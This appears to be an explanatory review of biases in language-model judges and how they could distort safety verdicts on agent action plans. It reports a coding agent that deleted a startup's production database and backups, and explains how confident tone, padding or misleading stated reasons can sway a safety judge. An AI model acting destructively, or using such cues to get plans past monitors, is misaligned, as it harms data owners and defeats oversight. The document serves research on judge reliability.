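# Biases of language-model judges when grading action plans for safety

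## What an LLM judge does, and how a plan differs from an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text from a prompt. An LLM judge is a language model that scores, compares or approves the output of a model, sometimes its own. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, miss much of what makes a long answer good. The first LLM judges graded answers. Newer ones also grade agents, language models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser, and some decide whether an agent's plan is safe to carry out. Researchers have documented several biases in how LLM judges grade answers, but whether those biases also distort verdicts on the safety of plans has to be tested separately.

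### What goes in and what comes out

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the basic procedure as $\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$. The item $x$ and its context $C$, usually a template of instructions, go into one prompt, and the evaluation $\mathcal{E}$ is whatever the model generates from it, such as a score from 1 to 10, a yes or no, or a choice. Bias is possible because the model receives the instructions, the candidate and any remarks by the candidate's author as a single input, and nothing in the procedure stops an irrelevant part of that input from affecting the verdict.

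Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, further divide the input into the type of grading, the criteria, the item being graded and an optional reference, such as a model answer. Besides the result, a judge can return an explanation and suggestions for improvement. A judge scores one candidate alone in pointwise grading and picks the better of two in pairwise grading. Li and colleagues point out that the two methods can disagree, since a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 but still not choose A in a direct comparison. Someone deciding whether to run a plan needs a pointwise verdict, because the better of two plans may still be unsafe.

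A safety judge also needs a safety policy, the written rules for deciding between safe and unsafe. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) treats the judge's verdict as a function of the policy and the agent's trajectory, and the verdict can only be SAFE or UNSAFE. A trajectory is the record of an agent's run. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on models that guard agents, defines it as the user's request, the tools available to the agent, and a series of actions, each paired with the observation that followed it. Many trajectories also contain the agent's written reasoning.

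An action plan is an ordered list of steps that an agent proposes to take, and the judge gives its verdict before the agent carries out any of them. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge of this kind for robots and other agents that act in physical space. The judge receives an instruction, an image of the surroundings and the complete plan. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a task between grading an answer and grading a whole plan. Its judge receives the user's instruction, the current state of the computer's interface and one proposed action, and returns "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". This judge sees the new state after every allowed action, while a judge of a whole plan never sees the result of any step. Results for one of these tasks may not hold for another.

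### A plan to free disk space

An invented case makes the rest easier to follow. The main disk of a company server is nearly full, and the only backup of the customer database is a file on that disk. An employee asks an agent to free some space, and the agent proposes six steps:

1. Measure how much space each folder on the main disk takes up.
2. Delete cached installation packages.
3. Move the database backup from the main disk to the scratch folder on a second disk.
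4. Compress log files older than thirty days.
5. Empty the scratch folder.
6. Measure the free space again and report it.

Moving a backup loses no data, and emptying a scratch folder, where programs leave temporary files, is routine. But in this order, the agent moves the only backup into the scratch folder and then deletes everything in it. The company's safety policy forbids the agent to destroy data that nobody can recover, so the correct verdict is unsafe. Suppose the judge's prompt also includes a description of the disks and the fact that no other backup exists, so the judge has all the information it needs.

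### Bias, jitter and lack of skill

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the qualities of a candidate that matter to the task ($Q$) from features that do not, such as tone or length ($Z$), and from the surrounding context ($C$). An ideal verdict depends on $Q$ alone. A judge is biased when changes in $Z$ or $C$ systematically shift its verdicts while $Q$ stays fixed, so a judge can be wrong without being biased. A test for bias changes one feature that should not matter, keeps the content fixed, and checks whether the verdict changes in a consistent direction.

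Holding the content fixed is hard. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses fixed templates for some changes, which leave the body of the answer exactly the same. For others, a language model rewrites the answer, and human raters check that its apparent quality has not changed. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) also use a model to rewrite answers, but they concede that the rewrites may alter more than the intended feature. They add that a judge may be right to mark down an implausible fake citation.

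A changed verdict can also be chance. LLM judges sometimes contradict themselves on the identical prompt, even at temperature zero, the setting that should make output repeatable. Jitter is the share of verdicts that change in this way. The flip rate is the share that change after a change that should not matter, and Weng and colleagues subtract jitter from it:

$$\text{excess flip rate} = \text{flip rate} - \text{jitter}$$

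One of their judges, GPT-5.4-mini, changed 6.8% of its verdicts when it was run again with the policy unchanged, and 7 to 9% under each kind of rewording. For rewordings that kept the policy's meaning, the excess over this baseline was 1.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The excess does not show the direction of a feature's effect. If padding a plan changes "unsafe" to "safe" as often as the reverse, the judge is unstable under padding but does not favour it. The direction can also differ between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), several judges preferred longer answers, while the Claude judge leaned towards shorter ones. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added padding and citations to both the better and the worse answer. If they had padded only the worse answer, a judge that marks padding down would have looked accurate.

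A judge can also err through lack of skill. If a judge prefers an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7 because it missed the mistake, Zhou and colleagues call this a judgment error. They object that earlier benchmarks, including the widely used bias collection CALM, count such errors as bias. In the server example, a judge that approves the plan in every wording has missed the danger, while a judge that rejects the plain version but approves a more confident version of the same six steps is biased. The first judge cannot show this bias, because it already approves the plain version. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues measure bias only on cases that the judge got right before the change.

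### Five biases in a verdict on the server plan

Position bias is a preference for a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose the employee asks for a second plan, and this one copies the backup to another server before changing anything. A judge that favours the first position picks whichever plan comes first, even if it is the dangerous one. Zheng and colleagues described this bias in 2023 in judges of chat assistants. This form of the bias requires at least two candidates, so it cannot affect a pointwise verdict on a single plan.

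Verbosity bias is a preference for longer text even when the extra length adds nothing useful. The agent could pad each step of its plan with a few sentences on what log files are and why full disks slow a server down. A judge with this bias could then change its verdict from unsafe to safe, even though the steps are the same.

Tone bias is a change of verdict that comes from confident or hesitant wording alone. For example, the judge approves a plan that opens with "this clean-up is undoubtedly safe" but rejects the same plan when it opens with "this clean-up should be safe". Authority bias is similar enough to group with tone bias. It occurs when the judge approves a plan because the agent cites a source or an expert that adds no real support, such as a maintenance handbook with nothing in it about backups.

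Rationale deference means that a judge accepts an author's stated reasons instead of checking the steps. For example, the agent might note beside step 5 that the scratch folder holds only temporary files. That was true when the agent wrote the plan, but it will be false by step 5, after the agent has moved the backup there. A judge that relies on the note will not trace the earlier steps and catch the error. This bias is harder to isolate than a preference for padding, because a stated reason can also be relevant evidence. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) addresses this by keeping an agent's actions and observations fixed and changing only the written reasoning.

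Rewording inconsistency is a change of verdict when someone rephrases the judge's instructions without changing their meaning. For example, the company's policy might forbid destroying unrecoverable data "unless the owner has approved it", and an editor might move this exception into a separate section at the top. Nobody has approved anything, so the exception is irrelevant to the plan in both versions, but the verdict changes. Weng and colleagues use rewrites of this kind, after three annotators have certified that the meaning is the same. These changes need not favour one side, so how often they occur beyond the rate expected from jitter matters more than whether they go in a consistent direction.

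### Two kinds of error

A judge can pass an unsafe plan, which is a false acceptance, or flag a safe one, which is a false alarm. A bias can cause either error, depending on which plan has the biasing feature and whether the judge favors or penalizes it. In the server example, the company loses its backup if the judge makes a false acceptance. A false alarm on a harmless version of the plan takes up some staff time while the disk stays full.

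Plain names are useful here because papers differ on which class they call positive. Chen and colleagues treat "unsafe" as positive, so a dangerous plan that their judge accepts is a false negative. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), which is about plan validity rather than safety, treats "valid" as positive, so an invalid plan that the judge accepts is a false positive. Comparing the two papers' false positive rates would mean comparing needless alarms with wrongful approvals.

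Accuracy alone does not help much in evaluating a judge. If 5 plans in 100 are unsafe, a judge that approves every plan is right 95% of the time but has a false acceptance rate of 100%.

### How a plan differs from an answer

Plans differ from answers in four ways that make it risky to apply results from one to the other. These differences are reasons to repeat the tests on plans, but they don't show that the biases are larger there. A judge that has to work out what each step does to the disks might be less influenced by tone. Even when judges grade answers, the biases have changed over time. Lukassen and colleagues found that position bias has almost disappeared from LLM judges of 2026, and that these judges penalise padding that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded.

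**A plan can be dangerous because of the order of its steps.** Chen and colleagues built a small test set of such plans, and describe one that turns on a burner and then places napkins beside the stove. Each step would be harmless in the kitchen's initial state, but together they may start a fire. In the server plan, the backup survives if the agent empties the scratch folder before moving the file there, but not if it moves the file first. No single step of that plan is wrong, whereas a wrong answer to an arithmetic question usually contains a wrong line that a judge can point to. Proofs and computer programs probably fall somewhere in between. Researchers testing for bias can swap two candidate plans and leave both intact, but shuffling the steps within a plan changes what it does, so a new verdict after the shuffle is not evidence of bias.

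**The verdict depends on predicted effects.** A judge can grade a sum from what is on the page, but to grade a plan it has to predict what the server will do, which may depend on a fact the plan does not mention. *DreamGuard* (2026) gives this prediction to a separate component, which ordinary LLM judges lack. The component estimates the next state before each action and scores both the immediate hazard and the accumulated risk. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, said that a coding agent deleted the firm's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026 with one call to the cloud provider. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, adds that the agent had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment, and that the backups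 were on the same volume as the live data. A three-month-old backup survived. A judge that saw only the proposed command could not have known about the shared volume. If it had approved the command, the mistake would have come from missing information, which a fair test of bias has to rule out first.

**A judge grading a plan has no observations yet to check the author's claims against.** In a trajectory, a listing of the scratch folder after step 3 would show the backup there, and the remark about temporary files would be plainly false. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that run their own checks and base the verdict on the results. Such a judge could search the company's systems for a second backup, but it could not observe the result of a step that has not happened. The author's reasons therefore make up a larger share of the information the judge has. This might increase rationale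 deference, or it might equally lead the judge to flag whatever it cannot confirm, which would produce false alarms.

**One unsafe step can make the whole plan unsafe.** A judge scoring an essay out of ten can take off a point for a weak paragraph, but a safety verdict can't average good steps with bad ones. In the server plan, the four harmless steps do not make up for the loss of the backup. Steps also interact, so the judge has to check combinations as well as single steps. A six-step plan has 15 pairs of steps, and a twenty-step plan has 190. A bias that leads a judge to overlook one step might barely change a quality score and still turn a correct rejection into a false acceptance. Conversely, a bias that is easy to measure in scores may not change the verdicts. For example, a confident tone might add half a point to every score out of ten without ever moving a plan from unsafe to safe.

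## Experiments that change the order or length of answers

Order is the easiest feature of a prompt to change without altering the content, because an experimenter only has to swap two texts. Length is harder, because most ways of making a text longer also change its content. Researchers have studied the effects of both mainly on answers to general questions and on summaries, and results for recent judges differ widely between models.

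### The swap test

A swap test for position bias has four steps:

1. Show the judge a question with answer A first and answer B second, and record its choice.
2. Show it the same question in a fresh prompt with B first and A second.
3. Translate both choices from positions into answers. In the second prompt, a vote for the first text is a vote for B.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, and count the pairs in which the two choices disagree.

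Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. In all remaining pairs, a judge that may not declare a tie picks the same position twice. Preference fairness measures how evenly these inconsistent pairs split between the first position and the second. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to 15 judges in more than 150,000 evaluations. They also measured repetition stability, which is high when jitter is low. Their paper, *Judging the Judges*, is different from the 2026 paper with the same main title.

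Suppose three judges each grade 100 pairs in both orders, without ties:

| Judge | Same answer wins twice | First position wins twice | Second position wins twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first text | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Guesses at random (expected counts) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Picks the better text in 50 clear pairs and the first text in 50 close ones | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The random guesser has the same position consistency as the judge that settles close pairs by position. Their preference fairness differs because the guesser's 50 inconsistent pairs are split evenly between those favoring the first answer shown and those favoring the second.

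Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, use a single number for the lean towards one position. They take the share $P$ of verdicts, over both orders, that go to the first text, and measure its distance from one half. If $F$ and $S$ are the numbers of pairs in which the first and the second position win twice, and $N$ is the number of pairs, then without ties

$$\left|P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| = \frac{|F - S|}{2N}.$$

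The judge that always picks the first text scores 0.5, the judge that guesses at random scores 0, and the judge that settles close pairs by position scores 0.25. A score of zero therefore does not guarantee that a judge is useful. Because the score is an absolute value, it also does not show which position the judge favours.

Detecting position bias requires swapping the order of the texts, because a judge that always picks the first one gives the same answer every time the same prompt is rerun. Norman and colleagues found a similar pattern in two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, but they also had the highest position bias in the study, at 0.192 and 0.125 respectively.

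Nor is one order enough. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the judge picks A divided by the chance that it picks B. They split the log-odds into a preference $\theta$, which stays with the answer, and a position term $\beta$, which changes sign when the answers trade places:

$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta.$$

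Adding and subtracting the two equations gives $\theta = (\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BA})/4$ and $\beta = (\ell_{AB} - \ell_{BA})/4$. If a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second, then $\ell_{AB} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and $\ell_{BA} = 0$. Both $\theta$ and $\beta$ are therefore about 0.35, so half of A's lead when it comes first is due to its position. An experimenter who ran only that order could not tell whether the 80% came from quality, position or a mixture of the two.

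### Nearly equal answers in 2023

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran a well-known early swap test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups, in eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. To get pairs of nearly equal quality, they had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, with some randomness. Three judges then compared the two answers in both orders. In a second version of the prompt, they renamed the two assistants to find out whether the judges were responding to the position or to the label.

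| Judge | Prompt | Consistent | Favoured first | Favoured second | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | default | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | renamed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | default | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | renamed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | default | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | renamed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

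With the default prompt, every judge leaned towards the first answer, and GPT-4 contradicted itself in about a third of the pairs when the order was swapped. Renaming the assistants barely affected GPT-4 but greatly changed Claude-v1's results, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that Claude-v1 also favoured the name "Assistant A". A swap that moves the labels along with the texts would mix position bias with name bias.

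These judges are long out of date, and the pairs were deliberately hard. Zheng and colleagues concede that even people could not always tell the two answers apart. The figures describe how judges behaved when the answers were similar in quality, which is when position can most affect the verdict.

### Position bias in 2026

Norman and colleagues swapped the order of answers in MT-Bench comparisons in March and April 2026, using 21 judges from nine providers. Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002), Claude Opus 4.6 (0.004) and Kimi K2.5 (0.004) had almost no position bias. Qwen 3 8B was at the other end of the range, with 0.192. This means that, excluding ties, it chose one position in both orders in 38 more pairs per hundred than it chose the other position in both orders.

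Smaller and cheaper judges tended to do worse, but neither a judge's maker nor its release date reliably predicts its bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro and had one of the highest values. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 0.083, while GPT-4o from 2024 scored 0.045. Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built to reason before answering would all stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise reports that stronger judges have less position bias but still show some. Lukassen and colleagues' finding that the bias has almost disappeared holds only for the best of these 21 judges.

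The figures are much worse when the candidates are close. In April 2026 Lech Mazur, posting as @LechMazur (2026), announced a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median model flipped in 45% of the decisive pairs, and GPT-5.4 was worst at 66%. A judge that saw no difference between the stories and guessed without regard to position would flip in about half of the pairs, so indifference could explain most of the median rate. It is harder to explain GPT-5.4's rate without a position bias. A judge that has no real preference and picks one position with probability $p$, independently each time, flips with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so $p$ has to be about 0.78 to reach 66%.

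Zhang and colleagues found large differences between judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. They gave three judges the same stream of summary pairs in both orders, at temperature zero, and set aside ties and verdicts that survived the swap. The remaining cases depended on order:

| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | First won twice | Second won twice | Other patterns |
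|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

When Haiku 4.5 chose the same position twice, it chose the second in 794 of 795 pairs (99.87%). That percentage shows the direction of its inconsistent verdicts, not how often they occurred. Haiku 4.5 had 908 inconsistent verdicts, more than six times DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 142. The estimates of $\beta$, which is negative when a judge favours the second text, were −2.35 for Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the range of plausible values included zero.

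Yet Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench in Norman and colleagues' study. The texts and the prompts both differed, and the BayesJudge prompt made the judge output a single letter with no written reasoning. Either difference might account for the gap. Haiku 4.5's position bias on a new task cannot be inferred from one of these figures alone.

Even the same model can favour different positions in different experiments. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second text on SummEval, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also reports that it strongly prefers the second position when the answers are equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, the first answer won the majority of GPT-4o-mini's votes on 21 of 29 questions, which would be unlikely by chance ($p = 0.024$). The first answer won the majority of GPT-4.1-mini's votes on 17 of 29, which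 could easily happen by chance.

In the experiments on pairs of résumés in *Fragile Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first candidate when both came from the top quality tier and the second when both came from any of the bottom three tiers. Llama 3 8B also switched from first to second as quality fell, though at a different tier. With three options, the models tended to prefer the first when all were strong and later ones when all were weak. In some settings they preferred the middle one. If this pattern is general, a single $\beta$ per judge is too simple, because strong but opposite biases on good and bad pairs could average out to nearly zero. Weak summaries might then explain why GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the second text on SummEval, although neither paper tests this.

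### Separating length from content

Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias with a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased version before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

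Repetition is an obvious flaw, so a judge that passes this test may still favour longer text when the padding is less clumsy. But without repetition, it is again hard to separate length from quality. Ten different items may well be better than five, and people who write longer answers often do so because they have more to say. A judge's preference for longer answers in an ordinary data set may therefore reflect either a bias towards length or a real difference in quality.

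Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons between such answers can never settle this, however many there are. They use a standard model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that the judge picks answer $a$, shown first, over answer $b$ is

$$\Pr(a \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\theta$ is an answer's quality. In the simplest case, $x$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, $c$ is the judge's bonus for elaboration, and $\kappa$ is its bonus for the first position. Adding any $\delta$ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves all the predicted probabilities the same, because the two changes cancel in every comparison.

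Suppose the elaborate answer leads the terse one by 2 points on this scale. That lead could be 2 points of quality and no bias, or half a point of quality and 1.5 points of bias. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts and found that every value of $c$ fitted equally well. Using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. Calculating a "length-corrected" quality score from such data therefore requires an assumption about how length and quality are related.

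The position bonus $\kappa$ does not have this problem, because the judge sees the same pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to length. They write a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, so that both have the same $\theta$. When the judge compares the two, the quality terms cancel, and its verdicts depend only on $c$ and $\kappa$.

Their main experiment controls the content directly. Each answer to a factual question contains a fixed number of statements from a bank of true and false ones, and its quality is the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Regardless of quality, some answers are terse, while others add authoritative-sounding clauses that contain no information. Fifteen judges compared sets of 30 answers, five of which were entirely correct.

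The cheaper judges strongly preferred elaborate answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, $c$ was 1.78, or odds of about six to one in favour of the elaborate answer when quality is equal and position has no effect. When Xu and colleagues ranked the answers by how often this judge preferred them, the top five contained on average only half of the fully correct answers, and making more comparisons did not improve this. The values of $c$ for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite were similar, at 1.45 and 1.32. The most capable judges did not show this bias, and at least one judge mildly preferred brevity.

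In a separate test using answers with equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time, but obvious filler counted against an answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that judges reward the appearance of substance rather than length itself. The effect of padding therefore depends on its kind, which helps explain why Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 penalise it. However, clauses that sound authoritative change an answer's tone as well as its length, so $c$ may partly measure tone bias.

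Norman and colleagues got a more reassuring result by a different method. They computed the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict. Across 21 judges, the highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, which always chose the elaborate version in Xu and colleagues' probe. The two results are compatible because the MT-Bench answers differ in content as well as length, and by Xu and colleagues' argument the correlation cannot separate the two. If the longer MT-Bench answers tend to be better, an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation, and a value near zero could hide a preference for short answers. The low correlations do show that length alone is a very weak predictor of which answer a modern judge will pick on this benchmark.

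The direction of length bias also varies by model family. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the Claude judge tended to prefer shorter answers. Averaging over judges could therefore hide opposite tendencies.

### The same tests on plans

In all these experiments, a judge chose between texts, and none of the texts was a plan for an agent. This kind of position bias needs at least two candidates, so it matters only when an agent proposes several plans and the judge picks one, or when a judge compares two trajectories.

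In those settings, the results on close pairs are the most worrying. Suppose two versions of the server plan differ only in whether the agent empties the scratch folder before or after it moves the backup there. A judge that traces the steps will see that emptying the folder afterwards deletes the backup, but one that misses this is comparing two nearly identical texts, much like the edited stories in Mazur's benchmark. The order in which it reads the plans may then determine which one it prefers, and so whether the company keeps its backup. This is an inference from results on stories and summaries, but a swap test on such pairs of plans would be easy to run.

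The effect of length is harder to interpret, because the extra steps in a longer plan may make it safer or riskier. Suppose the agent adds a step that lists the contents of the scratch folder and stops if it finds anything except temporary files. This step makes the plan longer and saves the backup. A step that deletes old disk snapshots would add the same length but make the plan more dangerous. A higher approval rate for long plans is therefore not, by itself, evidence of verbosity bias.

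Zheng and colleagues' repetitive list would not work here either, because repeating a list in a plan tells the agent to carry out every step twice, whereas in an answer it only wastes the reader's time. The padding has to go into the descriptions of the steps, while the commands stay the same. This is a version of Xu and colleagues' paired design, and it works only if the added sentences have no bearing on safety. For example, a remark about the history of log files would be suitable, but a remark that the agent can download the installation packages again would not, because it gives the judge a good reason to accept step 2.

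GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate answer in every pairwise comparison, but this does not show that its bias is large, because even a slight preference for elaboration can decide every comparison between equally good answers. In pointwise grading, the judge gives a safety verdict on a single plan and has no tie to break, so the pairwise results do not show how often elaboration would change that verdict.

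An experimenter could test how length affects approval by writing short and long versions of a safe and an unsafe form of each plan, then having the judge grade each of the four versions separately. If the added length raised approvals of unsafe plans as much as safe ones, the judge would be responding to the extra text. If it raised approvals of only the safe plans, the longer descriptions would probably be helping the judge understand the steps. A judge that penalizes padding might instead reject more plans of both kinds, which would mean fewer false acceptances and more false alarms.

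## Experiments that change an answer's tone, cited authority or stated reasons

As with length, testing the effect of tone, citations or stated reasons requires rewriting the answer. But in ordinary life these features help people judge a claim, since people who sound sure are often right and a citation usually leads to a real source. To show bias, an experimenter therefore has to show both that the verdict changed and that the judge had no good reason to change it.

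### Adding one cue at a time

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) built CALM, a collection of twelve biases that they test in much the same way. They give the judge a question with two answers, one better than the other, and record its choice. Then they add one cue, such as a fake citation, to an answer or to the instructions, and ask again. They also resend the original prompt unchanged. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is added, and the consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the original prompt is repeated. The excess flip rate is the consistency rate minus the robustness rate.

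For the authority test, a language model invents a book, a web address or a quotation to support an answer. ChatGPT changed 33.8% of its verdicts after this addition, against 9.4% when the test was repeated without it, a difference of about 24 points. For Claude 3.5 the difference was 5 points. GPT-4-Turbo changed 15.4% of its verdicts with a citation and 14.4% on repetition, so the citation had almost no measurable effect. These differences are approximate, because Ye and colleagues measured the repetition rate on 439 questions and the effect of citations on only 150 of them. Invented web addresses affected verdicts less than invented books and quotations did.

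Lukassen and colleagues reused CALM's data in October 2026 and found two flaws in it. The released files always show the better answer first, so a judge that favours the first position looks accurate. Most of the released citations belong to other questions, apparently because of a mix-up, so a judge could reasonably mark down an answer for citing a book on an unrelated subject.

Zhou and colleagues also cover twelve biases in their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, though not the same twelve. They start from pairs of answers that people have ranked. For biases of style, a model rewrites both answers: it adds the feature to the worse one and weakens or removes it in the better one. A second, stronger model then grades the rewritten pair, and Zhou and colleagues keep the pair only if this model still agrees with the human ranking. This left 380 pairs for authority and 351 for assertiveness, their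 name for a confident tone. Their main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong:

| Judge | Citation | Confident tone | Needless detail | Reflective phrase | All twelve biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 11.4% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 8.5% | 12.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 5.8% | 9.0% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 12.4% |
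| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 17.7% | 12.5% | 7.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 35.3% | 45.5% | 13.5% | 35.2% |

Prometheus-7B changed 68.4% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer sounded confident, even though its developers had fine-tuned it for grading.

The percentages include jitter, which Zhou and colleagues do not subtract, but they do report how many verdicts moved each way. Across all twelve biases and 4,504 pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times, as expected from a judge that rewards the cues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. That is a net loss of 93 verdicts, about 2% of the pairs, so a good part of its 10.2% may be jitter. Some of the 291 improvements may also come from penalising the cues, which mostly favour the worse answer.

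### From rewarding citations to punishing them

To measure the direction of the effect, Lukassen and colleagues wrote new citations with CALM's prompts and tried each one on both answers, as they did with padding. They also tried CALM's cheerful, sad, angry and fearful rewrites on both answers. The figures below are changes, in percentage points, in the share of verdicts for the answer with the cue. A negative number means the judge chose an answer less often when it had the cue.

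| Judge | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer | Emotional tone on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −14 | −61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 | −77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 | −55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 | −60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −22 | −38 | −70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −22 | −36 | −68 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo shows authority bias in the usual sense of favoring an answer because it cites a source. The other six judges favor an answer less when it cites an invented source, and this effect is strong in all five judges from 2026. JudgeBiasBench adds citations only to worse answers, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low result of 3.1% there could mean that it ignores citations or that it penalizes them.

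The same study covers eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. This makes them fast and cheap. A typical LLM judge from 2026 costs 37 times as much per verdict. All eight were also less likely to choose an answer when it had a citation, though the effect was slight in some of them. The median model chose the better answer 66% of the time when neither answer had a citation, 81% when the worse answer had one and 41% when the better answer had one. The citation caused both changes, so the rise to 81% is not a sign of good judgment.

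When a note said that 60 to 90% of people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 more verdicts per hundred than expected by chance. Perplexity Decider and Clef, two typed decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B, changed 26 and 27 more per hundred. Converting the model to a decision model made it more deferential to claims about popular opinion, but Lukassen and colleagues cannot say whether the cause was the extra training, the format of the request or the missing explanation.

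Newer judges are less biased on some tests but not all. Averaged over Lukassen and colleagues' twelve tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo reacted wrongly in 14.0 more cases per hundred than expected by chance, GPT-4o in 8.7, the median LLM judge from 2026 in 9.7 and the median typed decision model in 11.5. Position bias has declined since GPT-4o, but larger penalties for citations on good answers have offset much of that decline.

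### Confident and hesitant wording

Epistemic markers, such as "certainly" and "I'm not sure", change how sure an answer sounds without changing what it claims. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how these phrases affect language-model judges. They used 2,000 answers that two chatbots had given to factual questions and that people had marked correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added a strengthening phrase to one copy of each answer and a weakening phrase to another. It chose from the twenty phrases of each kind that language models use most, in proportion to how often they occur. Human annotators checked the results and smoothed out awkward sentences.

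The judge saw the question, a reference answer and one candidate, and had to call the candidate correct or incorrect. This is pointwise grading with two possible verdicts, so it resembles a safety check more closely than the pairwise tests do. For the answers that GPT-4 had written, the two Llama judges agreed with the human labels as follows:

| Judge | Answers | Plain | Strengthened | Weakened |
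|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | correct | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | incorrect | 46.8% | 61.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | correct | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | incorrect | 67.9% | 73.7% | 76.2% |

Hedging made the small judge much stricter with both correct and incorrect answers. It rejected about half of the hedged correct answers, and it caught far more of the incorrect ones than it did without hedging. Someone who tested only incorrect answers would conclude that hedging improves the judge. The large judge also became stricter, but its rejection rate for correct answers rose by only 3 points.

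Most of the judges tested by Lee and colleagues treated plain answers best, answers with strengthening phrases somewhat worse, and answers with weakening phrases worst. Zhou and colleagues tested confident tone by making the worse answer more assertive and the better one less so, so a judge could change its verdict because it favours confidence or because it penalises reserve. Lee and colleagues can separate the two effects because they kept a plain version, and their results suggest that the reserve is the cause.

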